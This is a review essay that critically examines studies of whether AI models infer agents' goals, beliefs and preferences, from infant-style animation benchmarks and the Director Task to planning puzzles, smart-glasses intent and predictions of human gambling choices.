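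The claim about the networks is also uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite, that the networks wrongly extended their expectation of efficiency to inefficient agents. They compared two agents taking the same detour, whereas Stojnić and colleagues compared one agent taking two paths. This difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Overall, a hypothetical model that gave every video the same surprise score matched the infants better than any of the networks did. This is partly because the infants showed no clear expectation in four of the six tasks, and equal scores fit that result well.

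The video network seemed to do better than the infants when the agent's usual object was inaccessible. However, it may have learned only that agents go to objects and can't pass through walls. When one object is walled off, the agent can reach only the other, so its path is easier to predict whatever it prefers.

These small networks were trained only on the benchmark's own episodes, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The shortcuts they learned are still worth checking for in larger models.

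### Inferring a hidden obstacle

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, developed the other benchmark at about the same time, with 3D animations that include ramps, platforms, doors and bridges. It has four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences.** An agent has chosen one object over another. The observer should expect it to choose the same object when the objects move or the obstacles change.
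- **Action efficiency.** The agent has jumped over or gone around an obstacle. The observer should expect a more direct path once the obstacle no longer requires the old one.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent swerves or jumps behind a screen. The observer should infer that something is in the way there.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent overcomes a harder obstacle for one object than for another. The observer should infer that it values the first object more, as the ten-month-olds did.

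When the screen falls in the hidden-obstacle scenario, the expected video shows a wall that justifies the agent's path. Some surprising videos show an empty space. A network could pass the test by learning that empty spaces are surprising, so other surprising videos show a low wall or a wall with a doorway, which the agent could have gotten past more easily. The agent in this scenario knows more than the observer, but the observer doesn't have to attribute a belief to it, because he only needs to add a wall to his picture of the real scene.

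The efficiency scenario has similar controls. A network might learn that agents jump whenever a scene contains an obstacle, so in some videos the obstacle is outside the agent's path. It might also learn that agents always move in straight lines, so in other videos the agent goes straight through a solid wall, which should be surprising.

Adults rated the videos meant to be surprising as more surprising, on average. An extended version of ToMnet did reasonably well when its training and test scenes were similar, but much worse when the layouts or scenarios differed. A Bayesian planner with a physics simulation generalised better. Like the other Bayesian model, it started with much of the required knowledge built in.

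Shu and colleagues left out false beliefs deliberately. They wanted to test an understanding that young children have before they can pass false-belief tasks.

### Two agents pushing the same object

An agent in a maze usually has to get close to an object to take it, which makes its goal fairly easy to guess. Goals are harder to guess when two agents push, pull and block each other. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to create PHASE, a set of 500 animations of such interactions. The agents are two trapezoids of different sizes and strengths that move among walls, circles and coloured landmarks. Each agent has one of 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping the other agent away from it.

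The researchers asked 200 people to judge 100 of these animations. On average, people identified an agent's goal correctly 78% of the time and the relationship between the agents (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time.

Ying and colleagues compared these judgements with those of SIMPLE, a model that combines inverse planning with physics. SIMPLE starts with several hypotheses about the agents' goals, relationship and strengths, and simulates how the agents would move under each one. It then finds a stretch of the animation that the simulation fits badly, uses it to propose a revised hypothesis, and accepts or rejects the revision. After six rounds, it assigns a probability to each goal and relationship.

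SIMPLE was the most accurate model overall, and its goal judgements did not differ significantly from people's in three of the four kinds of scene. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.82 with people's goal judgements, compared with less than 0.6 for every other model. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on PHASE animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025, were both less accurate overall than SIMPLE, and both were much worse at identifying goals than relationships.

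SIMPLE did worst in scenes where the agents competed for an object. It identified 59% of the goals (confidence interval 41% to 77%), while people identified 76%. It often misclassified competition as an attempt to obstruct the other agent. It still classified 91% of the relationships correctly, whereas SocialGNN got none of them right. Two agents in a tug of war move together with the object between them, and SocialGNN often classified this as cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly in these scenes, which Ying and colleagues suggest may be partly due to a lack of physical common sense.

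A version of inverse planning without physics detected that agents were pursuing independent goals, but identified only 35% of those goals. For example, it could detect that an agent was touching a circle, but not whether the agent was strong enough to push the circle to a landmark.

SIMPLE appears to use much the same simulator that produced the animations, which gives it an advantage over the networks. It also needs many simulations for each judgement.

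Unlike the Bayesian models for the two infant benchmarks, SIMPLE represents beliefs. The agents can see only part of the scene, so SIMPLE simulates each one with 50 guesses about where the unseen things are. An agent that wants the blue circle but hasn't seen it might search a nearby area first, even if the circle is elsewhere. An observer who considered only the real positions would find this search inefficient.

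However, PHASE scores only goals and relationships. Ying and colleagues did not compare SIMPLE with a version whose agents can see everything, so their results don't show how much the beliefs contribute.

### Chasing and coaxing

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, compared goals and mental states more directly. They took silent two-triangle animations that psychologists have long used with people and showed them to nine vision-language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the goal-directed clips, one triangle chases or follows the other. In the mental-state clips, one persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In the random clips, the two drift independently.

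The models wrote a free-form description of each clip. Three other language models then scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the events. The last column of the table combines both scores into a distance from the published averages for typical adults.

| Clips | Intention | Fit | Distance from typical adults |
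|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| Mental-state | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 |
| Random | 0.92 | 2.57 | 0.88 |

Typical adults score 4.3 for intention and 1.7 for fit on the mental-state clips. The models averaged 2.31 for intention, not much higher than their score for chases, as if they had described coaxing as following. The nine models ranged from 1.00 to 3.08, all closer to the published average for autistic adults than to the average for typical adults, although Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a reference point and not as a diagnosis.

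We would expect this pattern from models that recognise goals but not mental states. However, there were only four clips of each kind, so one badly understood clip could noticeably change an average. The models also saw each clip of about 20 seconds only as a grid of 16 still frames, more than a second apart. A small hesitation that makes a movement look like coaxing could easily fall between two frames.

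When the frames were numbered to show their order, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the mental-state clips, less to the goal-directed ones and the least to the random ones. None did so without the numbers. But numbering the frames hardly changed the average for the mental-state clips, so trouble with the order of the frames can't explain most of the gap.

The scoring is another weakness. Human raters produced the adult averages, but language models scored the new descriptions. The models' scores agreed closely with human scores on 14 example descriptions, but nobody checked their scores for the descriptions in the experiment. Like the human raters, the models were also given the type of clip being described and what was supposed to happen in it.

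Zhang and colleagues also reversed the order of the frames for four of the models. In reverse, a triangle that coaxes another out of a box would appear to lead it back in, so the descriptions should fit the original story less well. Yet the average fit for the mental-state clips fell only from 1.08 to 1.06, and the average for intention from 2.65 to 2.56. This suggests that the descriptions depended more on how the shapes were arranged than on what one triangle was doing to the other, but it is not conclusive, because the fit was already low and the models ran only once on each reversed clip.

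When the models saw only a single frame from the middle of each mental-state clip, their descriptions still scored 1.96 for intention. For the random clips, a single frame raised the score from 0.98 to 1.48. The models must therefore attribute some intention because of how the scene looks, or because they were told it was an animation.

### Recognising what someone else can see

If models attribute goals but not mental states, they should do well when a scene makes the goal clear and badly when they must consider another person's view. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 37 vision-language models. Its IntentBench has 100 questions about intentions in ambiguous social scenes. Its PerspectBench adapts a classic task in which a child has to say how three toy mountains look from another position. The adapted version uses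 an arrangement of cans, with a doll facing them from different angles.

All 37 models did better than chance on intentions, and the best came close to human accuracy, but none did better than chance on perspectives. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on perspectives, and models' scores on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03).

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests differ in other ways. Pictures like those in IntentBench may be common in training data, while pictures of a doll facing some cans are unusual. The models may also have struggled to recognise simple visual patterns. The researchers answer that random visual errors would have produced scores near chance, but the models scored below chance, as children do when they choose their own view instead of the doll's.

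That is a good reason to think the models favoured their own view. But working out how the cans look from the doll's side requires mental rotation, which a model might be unable to do even if it understood that the doll sees something different. PerspectBench is therefore only indirect evidence about belief attribution.

Zhang and colleagues also gave their nine models the Director Task, which needs less spatial reasoning. A model sees a small, a medium and a large block. A screen hides the large one from a director on the other side of the table, who then asks for the largest block to be moved. The director must mean the medium block, because he can't see the large one.

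The models were right 71% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12% of the time when asked which block to move. They usually chose a block that the director couldn't see. Seven of the nine models chose the wrong block in all 12 scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right one every time.

When the researchers asked again what the director could see, and then which block to move, accuracy on the second question rose to 59%. So most of the models could often work out what he saw, but did not use it unless prompted. This resembles the compromise Csibra and Gergely considered, in which infants understand minds but usually skip the extra work of attributing beliefs. Adults make similar mistakes, though less often.

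To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers removed the screen or moved the director to the model's side of the table. The seven models they retested then chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes, so they were able to identify the blocks and follow the instruction.

The task depends on what the director can see and doesn't require him to have a false belief. A model could pass by learning to ignore blocks hidden from him. But a model that doesn't use what someone can see is unlikely to keep track of that person's false beliefs.

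### Goals or familiar patterns?

These results may mean that the models have something like a teleological stance. They recognise a chase, predict that agents will take short paths, and identify intentions in everyday scenes, but they do poorly when the explanation depends on what someone sees or thinks.

The other reading is that trained models match patterns of movement to familiar stories. Two shapes that stay close together suggest a chase, and a person with a cake and candles suggests a birthday. In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) tested four models on 30 pictures and found some direct evidence for this. The smaller models sometimes named the right intention on the basis of the wrong visual cues, which a score for correct answers alone would have missed. The models also struggled with complex situations such as bullying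 and cheating.

For the large vision-language models, the second reading explains the current evidence at least as well. A teleological observer has to relate an action to the constraints, as the infants did when they stopped expecting the circle to jump. The triangle clips don't vary the obstacles while keeping the movements the same, and a still picture in IntentBench shows no movement. Doing well on them therefore doesn't show that a model judges efficiency. AGENT comes closer to testing this because it changes the obstacles and includes controls for several shortcuts.

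To decide between the two readings, researchers could show a model the same detour with and without a wall and ask what the agent wants. If the model gives the same answer both times, it probably isn't using the constraints. They could also play the animations backwards as proper video and ask people to score the descriptions without telling them which version the model saw.

Testing whether a model attributes beliefs requires several matched cases. Suppose a walker has always gone around the courtyard wall because its gate was locked. The table shows where three kinds of observer would expect her to go next.

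| What happens to the gate | Observer considers her goal and the real layout | Observer also considers her beliefs | Observer expects her usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays locked | Around the wall | Around the wall | Around the wall |
| Someone unlocks it while she watches | Through the gate | Through the gate | Around the wall |
| Someone unlocks it while she is away | Through the gate | Around the wall | Around the wall |
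| Someone unlocks it while she is away, then tells her | Through the gate | Through the gate | Around the wall |

The usual false-belief test is the case where nobody tells her that the gate has been unlocked, but a model could pass it just by repeating her old path. To show that it attributes beliefs to her, the model must also predict that she will use the gate when she knows it is unlocked.

Even then, the model might have learned from familiar stories that people who leave the room come back with outdated beliefs. The researchers could let the walker watch through a window while she is away, so that the story sounds the same but she knows about the gate. They should also ask the model whether the gate is unlocked and whether she saw it happen. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the model missed what she saw or, like most models in the Director Task, noticed it but didn't use it.

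## How well do current models recognise goals in plans and everyday scenes?

Planning puzzles give researchers more control than animations because researchers can list every available action and every possible goal. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave such puzzles to four language models in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. "Zero-shot" means the models had no worked examples or training for the task.

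Ramírez and Geffner solved the same task with planning software. Each prompt described the starting situation, what every action requires and changes, a list of possible goals, and some of the agent's actions in order. The model had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the goal or goals with the highest score and explain its choice.

| Setting | Possible goals, on average | Actions in a full plan, on average | Problems at each level with actions missing |
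|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Blocks World | 20 | 15 | 246 |
| Driverlog (drivers, trucks and packages) | 7 | 22 | 84 |
| Dock-worker robots | 7 | 52 | 84 |

The models received 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in a plan. The missing actions could come from anywhere in the plan, so a model might be shown the agent stacking a block but not picking it up. More than half of the problems come from Blocks World, a block puzzle like Ramírez and Geffner's, so the overall averages depend heavily on the results there.

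### Counting the steps that a goal requires

Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a method that two of the team, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, had developed with Ramon Pereira. The method relies on landmarks, which in this version are actions that every plan for reaching a goal must include. Each goal's score is the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen.

Suppose block A is on top of block B, and blocks C and D are beside them on the table. The observer sees the agent take A off B and later pick up B, but doesn't see the agent put A down.

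| Goal | Landmarks | Score after the first action | Score after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on C | Take A off B, pick up B, put B on C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A on D | Take A off B, put A on D | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C on D | Pick up C, put C on D | 0 | 0 |

Putting A down is not a landmark for "B on C", because the agent could have put A on the table or on D. After the first action, the method ranks "A on D" higher only because that goal has fewer landmarks, although both goals require the action. The second action corrects the ranking.

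The method replaces the efficiency assumption with a weaker one, that the agent does whatever its goal makes unavoidable, so it does not check whether the agent took a needlessly long route. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a quick approximation is enough, and the method took about three seconds per problem.

### Accuracy and the number of guesses

The table shows the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, including ties. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, and GPT-4o is an older one. GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B are smaller models that anyone can download.

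| Method | 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

An answer counts as correct if the true goal is tied for first place, so a model that gave every goal the same score would be right every time. GPT-4o got 100% on Campus after seeing a tenth of the actions, but it named an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision. A model that names four goals gets a quarter of a point for that problem if one of them is right and zero if none is.

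| Method | Goals named, 10% of actions | Goals named, 100% | Precision, 10% of actions | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS | 4.9 | 1.3 | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16% | 32% |

GPT-OSS looks much better than the landmark method at 10%, but it named nearly four times as many goals and had lower precision. Naming several goals is often reasonable at that stage, because the observer in Blocks World has seen only one or two actions and there are 20 possible towers.

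Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models combine evidence from successive actions, while GPT-4o relies on prior knowledge of which goals are common and doesn't update on what the agent does. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with the fewest observed actions as with the most, as expected if it ignored them.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because GPT-4o made some use of the actions, though very little compared with GPT-OSS. It named fewer than half as many goals with 100% of the actions as with 10%, without becoming less accurate, so its precision doubled. Picking one goal at random would give a precision of roughly 10% to 12%. It is also unclear what prior knowledge GPT-4o could have used in Blocks World, since everyday experience doesn't make a tower of W, A and P more likely than one of W, O and M. Running the same prompts without any actions would show how much each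 model was guessing from the list of goals.

The scores at 10% to 70% are better evidence of goal recognition than the scores at 100%. At 100%, the agent has already reached its goal, so a model only has to work out the final arrangement accurately and find it on the list. It doesn't have to infer where the agent is heading.

### The reasons that the models gave

Gusmão and colleagues also read some of the models' explanations for the block problems and found that GPT-4o's often contradicted its scores or the problem. In one case it scored all the goals equally on the grounds that none mentioned a certain block, although several did. In another it justified its choice by citing blocks M and O, which the agent had not touched in any of the observed actions.

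GPT-OSS usually worked out the arrangement that the observed actions would produce, then counted how many of each goal's conditions were already true. This works well when the model is given the whole plan, but when actions are missing, it can mistake a half-built tower for the finished one. In one problem it found that the listed actions could not follow one another and scored every goal equally, a mistake made more understandable by the prompt, which never said that actions might be missing. Qwen 3.5 sometimes declared the sequence impossible and stopped, and for many problems it returned nothing, so its low scores are only weak evidence about its ability to recognise goals.

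GPT-5.4 handled missing actions better. In one problem, the agent took A off C, picked up P and put P on A. It could not have picked up P while holding A, so at least one action was missing. GPT-5.4 identified the gap and still chose the right goal, the only one with P on A.

One of GPT-5.4's mistakes is particularly relevant to efficiency. The agent put U on T, put C on U, and stopped, and that tower was one of the listed goals. GPT-5.4 chose a taller tower with R between U and T. An agent that wanted the taller tower could have built it in six actions. After putting U directly on T, it would have to take everything apart and start again, using 14 actions in total. GPT-5.4 explained that the agent seemed to be partway through a larger construction. Nobody had told it that the list of actions was complete, but even if more actions followed, putting U on T would waste effort for an agent building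 the taller tower.

The models wrote these explanations after their scores, so the explanations can't have guided the scores and may not describe how the models reached them. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order to make each model commit to its scores before explaining them. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-4o produced about 900 in the same answer format, so GPT-OSS had probably done a lot of reasoning before it wrote any scores. That extra reasoning may partly explain the gap between the two models. The researchers suggest asking for the reasoning first, which would test this.

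The order of the goals in the list also mattered. The models gave less weight to goals in the middle, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. Gusmão and colleagues ran each problem only once, so they could not estimate how much the scores vary between runs.

### What would she ask her glasses to do?

Models interpreting everyday scenes aren't given a list of actions and their effects. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested whether vision-language models could infer what someone wearing smart glasses would want from a digital assistant. They collected 3,482 video recordings from 363 people, totalling about 30 hours.

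The wearers acted out scripts, so the researchers knew the intended goal of each recording. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin with a different item in front of her, and the goal is to look up whether that item can be recycled. Besides the video, the models received a transcript of any speech, invented contents for apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of other recordings by the same person.

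In the multiple-choice version, the three wrong options came from other scripts. When these resembled the right answer, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When they were less similar, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. The human figures come from a subset of recordings on which annotators had agreed closely and which could be understood from sight and sound alone. People might do less well on the rest.

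An assistant has to come up with the goal itself rather than choose it from a list, and the models were much worse at that. A language model judged each answer as very relevant (1 point), borderline (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The best model scored about 57%, and the best of the smaller ones, which would be easier to run on a pair of glasses, scored about 49%. In an earlier version of the paper, which used slightly different data, Veerabadran and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen model scored 72% on multiple choice and 25% on open answers.

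The judge seems reliable enough. It had the intended goal and a description of the script. When comparing two answers, it agreed with human raters 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. But nobody asked people to produce open answers, so we don't know how far below human performance 57% is. Two people watching the recycling clip might reasonably suggest different requests.

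Assuming efficient action hardly helps with this task. The wearer's movements don't bring about the search for recycling rules, and taking a needlessly long route to the bin wouldn't make that goal less likely. A model has to know what people tend to want when they are holding rubbish they don't know how to dispose of. This knowledge is useful for an assistant, but a model could have it without being able to infer a goal from a detour.

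### Intentions in ordinary videos

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, used real, unscripted videos from the internet instead. Their benchmark, EscherVerse, has 8,000 questions about these clips. They tested 27 models from 2025 or earlier. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly, while 11 trained annotators averaged 91%, with individual scores from 85% to 95%.

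This gap mostly reflects questions about space and physics, such as where a hidden object is or how a scene looks from another position, which make up five of the six kinds. The sixth kind asks about actions and the intentions behind them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on these questions and GPT-5 scored 65%. Gu and colleagues give no separate human score for them, so the size of the gap in recognising intentions is unknown.

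Two features of the design could have raised the models' scores. A vision-language model wrote the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped check them, which may have removed some that Gemini found difficult. The annotators also rejected questions about ambiguous intentions or private mental states. This makes the answers more trustworthy but excludes cases like the friend pouring water, where the same movements fit several goals. Another feature could have lowered the scores. The models saw only 16 frames from each video, so they could have missed a brief movement that showed the person's goal.

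Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57% on the intention questions, and 64% after Gu and colleagues trained it on nearly 36,000 other, similar questions. The improvement could come from learning more about intentions, or from learning how this benchmark phrases its questions and answers.

### Learning how someone likes things done

A household robot that knows a person's goal may still need to learn how that person wants it carried out. Someone who asks for an apple may want it washed, or left on the table by the door. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 290 such preferences in simulated homes. A model sees three demonstrations of one user's behaviour, then gets a vague instruction in a new scene and must plan how to carry it out the way that user would like.

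The main experiments covered preferences about where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping fruit in the fridge, and preferences about order, such as washing before cooking. Xu and colleagues compared three conditions, in which the model planned straight from the demonstrations, first put the preference into words, or received the correct preference. The table shows the average number of actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the reference plan. Reference plans averaged 16 actions for placement and 36 for order.

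| Model and input | Preference | Plans directly | States the preference first | Receives the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Placement | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Order | 24.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5, text | Placement | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, text | Order | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is inferring the preference, not planning with it. This is clearly right for placement, since the plans were almost perfect once the models had the preference. It is only partly right for order, because the models' plans needed about ten corrections even when they had the correct preference. Those corrections account for most of the error that remained when the models planned from a preference they had stated themselves. Some of them may have been to plans that differed from the reference but would still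 have suited the user.

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 63% of the placement preferences and 52% of the order preferences from video. GPT-5.5 identified 92% and 78%, but it received written lists of actions and objects, so it didn't have to recognise them in video. In one typical failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was shown a user washing fruit before cutting it, then produced a plan that skipped the washing.

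Xu and colleagues also ran the test without demonstrations, which shows how much the models could guess from the instruction and the scene.

| Model and input | Placement, with demonstrations | Placement, without | Order, with demonstrations | Order, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63% | 32% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, text | 92% | 82% | 78% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 named most of the placement preferences without seeing the user do anything, so most of its high score on them reflects common sense about where things belong. Its results on the order preferences are much better evidence that it can learn from behaviour, because it could rarely guess those beforehand.

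The video model also relied on the surroundings. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 68% of the order preferences when the test took place in the same room as the demonstrations, with the same objects, and 52% in a new room. GPT-5.5's score fell less, from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues suggest that video models connect a preference partly with the layout of the room where they saw it.

A rule-based program produced the demonstrations, so the simulated users were more consistent than real people. In a real home, someone might skip washing an apple because she is in a hurry, and three demonstrations would then be a poor guide to her preferences.

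### Finding the odd one out

Some researchers use "intention" for something other than the outcome of an action. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had language models play a word game with six players. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and a spy receives a related one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word truthfully in one sentence, then everyone votes to remove a player. The spy wins if they are still in the game when two players remain, or if the vote is tied three times in a row.

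Players that described their word and voted without considering roles won 9.6% of their games as spies. Players that first inferred who was probably the spy, including whether they were the spy themselves, won 13.8%. Players that also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether other players' descriptions fitted their own word won 17.1%.

These percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins in 240 games, so the difference between the first two types could easily be due to chance. The types also faced different opponents. Each played only against the other two, so spies with the theorem prover never faced citizens who used it. If the players had voted at random, the spy would have won at least a third of the games, so the citizens clearly noticed who was different, but they could do so by comparing the meanings of sentences. Quan and colleagues acknowledge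 that their game reduces intention to a hidden role tied to a pair of words.

### Which tests require reasoning about efficiency?

These tests differ in whether a model must produce the goal itself, whether it matters how much effort the actions take, and whether the model could answer without using the agent's behaviour.

| Test | Answer | Does the cost of actions matter? | Could a model guess without the behaviour? |
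|---|---|---|---|
| Planning puzzles | Choice from a list | Sometimes | Hardly, in Blocks World |
| Smart glasses | Choice or open answer | Hardly | Often, from the objects and place |
| EscherVerse intention questions | Mostly choices | Unknown | Unknown |
| Household preferences | Stated preference and a plan | Hardly | Often for placement, rarely for order |
| Word game | Vote for a player | No | No |

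The planning puzzles bear most directly on efficiency, because every action has known effects and some goals would make the observed moves wasteful. GPT-5.4 clearly failed to use this information when it chose the taller tower. But good scores on the puzzles are weaker evidence that a model reasons about efficiency. GPT-OSS did well largely by checking which conditions were already true, and the landmark method by counting necessary steps. Neither approach requires comparing the agent's route with a more efficient one.

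In the household test, extra effort can reveal a preference. Going to the sink adds steps to preparing an apple, so a user who does it every time probably cares about washing. People drew a similar conclusion when several paths through a maze all bent through the same square. A model could also infer the preference from the repeated trips alone, without accounting for the effort, and it would get the same score on the benchmark.

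As with the detour around a wall, researchers could separate the two by changing how much effort the same behaviour takes. The user carrying an apple might pass the sink because the sink is on the shortest way to the table, or she might have gone out of her way to reach it. None of these studies includes that comparison.

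## How do language models misjudge people's reasons?

A model may infer from someone carrying an apple to the sink that she wants it washed. If researchers have a record of her goal or choice, they can count the model's answer as wrong when it conflicts with that record. Often they don't know what she wanted, so they ask other people what she seemed to want and check whether the model agrees with them. Disagreement doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the human judges may be wrong themselves.

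Suppose the woman in the courtyard goes round an unlocked gate because she thinks it is locked, but nearly everyone watching thinks she is avoiding a neighbour. A model that gives the same answer as the observers matches human judgement but gets her motive wrong. It would have to disagree with nearly everyone to correctly identify the gate as her reason.

### Predicting which gamble people take

Choices between gambles suit the first standard well, because psychologists have recorded what thousands of people chose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 such problems. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and in which participants received feedback.

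The benchmark for rational choice was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so someone who maximises expected value prefers it to a certain $45, but many people would take the $45. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and the pattern reverses for losses.

The models had to predict what one participant would choose, predict what proportion of participants would choose each gamble, or choose as if they were a participant. They either answered immediately or, with chain-of-thought prompting, wrote out their reasoning first. The results were similar for all three tasks. The table shows correlations for the first task.

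| Predictions by | With people's choices, immediate answer | With expected value, immediate answer | With people's choices, after reasoning | With expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

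After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. Reasoning brought the model's predictions much closer to the choices that maximise expected value, but only a little closer to what people chose.

The answer format explains little of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48. After reasoning, a model gave one answer per problem, whereas the human data show the share of people who chose each gamble. A share such as 65% can't match a yes-or-no benchmark exactly, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. But when the models predicted proportions instead, their correlations with expected value were only slightly lower.

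GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers had a different fault. When Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human choice to them, the best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4 Turbo sometimes used the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them. An observer who ignores probabilities would expect people to prefer a 10% chance of $50 to a certain $20, because the average of $50 and nothing is $25. Similarly, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that when models chose between gambles themselves without extended reasoning, they often responded only weakly to differences in expected value.

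Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people actually chose.

Mispredicting a choice is different from misattributing the reason for it, but a behaviour model that predicts badly will also mislead an observer who uses it to infer reasons from choices. Suppose someone pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. The ticket's expected value is $1. An observer who is sure that people maximise expected value has to conclude that the buyer enjoys lotteries or values the prize at more than $2 million. But the buyer may have given too much weight to a tiny chance.

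### Why the error can look human

The second experiment in the same study tested this backward reasoning. It used a 2017 task by Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 decisions, each a choice among sets of candies, by how strongly they suggested that the person choosing liked a particular candy, X. Another version used electric shocks instead of candies.

The rational way to infer how much someone values an item from her choice is inverse planning with a Boltzmann-like rule, which assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. Suppose every other candy is worth 1, and candy X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. If she takes X over one other candy, the probability that X is worth 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.64. If she gives up two candies for X, it rises to 0.73. With shocks, adding a second item to the alternative has the opposite effect. Suppose every other shock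 is worth −1, and shock X is equally likely to be worth −1 or −3. If she takes X to avoid one other shock, the probability that X is the mild one rises from 0.50 to 0.81. If she takes it to avoid two, the probability rises only to 0.73, because she is more likely to accept even a severe shock when the alternative is two others.

The models compared the decisions two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. After reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. The human rankings correlated closely with the rational model's, at 0.98 for candies and up to 0.93 for shocks.

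This experiment compares language models with human judges and with rational models, but not with a record of what the chooser liked. The high correlations show that GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, but both could be wrong.

Liu and colleagues think people often expect others to choose more rationally than people actually do. This could explain why a language model's imitation of human decisions seems believable to a human judge even when it doesn't match what people do. If so, asking people whether a simulated person seems realistic would miss the error.

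The study didn't ask people to predict the choices in choices13k, so we can't tell whether the models predicted worse than a person would. Earlier research found that people expect others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they are themselves, so human predictions might also have been too close to expected value.

### Do newer models overestimate people?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies use other tasks. In the best known, *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five models play "guess the number", in which everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is half and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so 25 is a good guess. If the others have worked that out, 12 or 13 is better, and so on down to 0. The number someone picks therefore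 depends partly on how much reasoning they expect from the others.

The researchers recreated 16 versions of the game that people had played in earlier experiments. They described the opponents to each model, told it that it had the same skills and education as those opponents, and collected 50 answers per version. The models generally picked lower numbers than people had. HSE University's press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

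The paper's main comparison can't show that the models overestimate people, because a player who predicted everyone perfectly would also pick a number below the average. If the others average 27 and the target is half the average, the best guess is about 13. The table's fourth column gives this best guess for four of the games, calculated from the human average. The paper doesn't measure how often the models would win.

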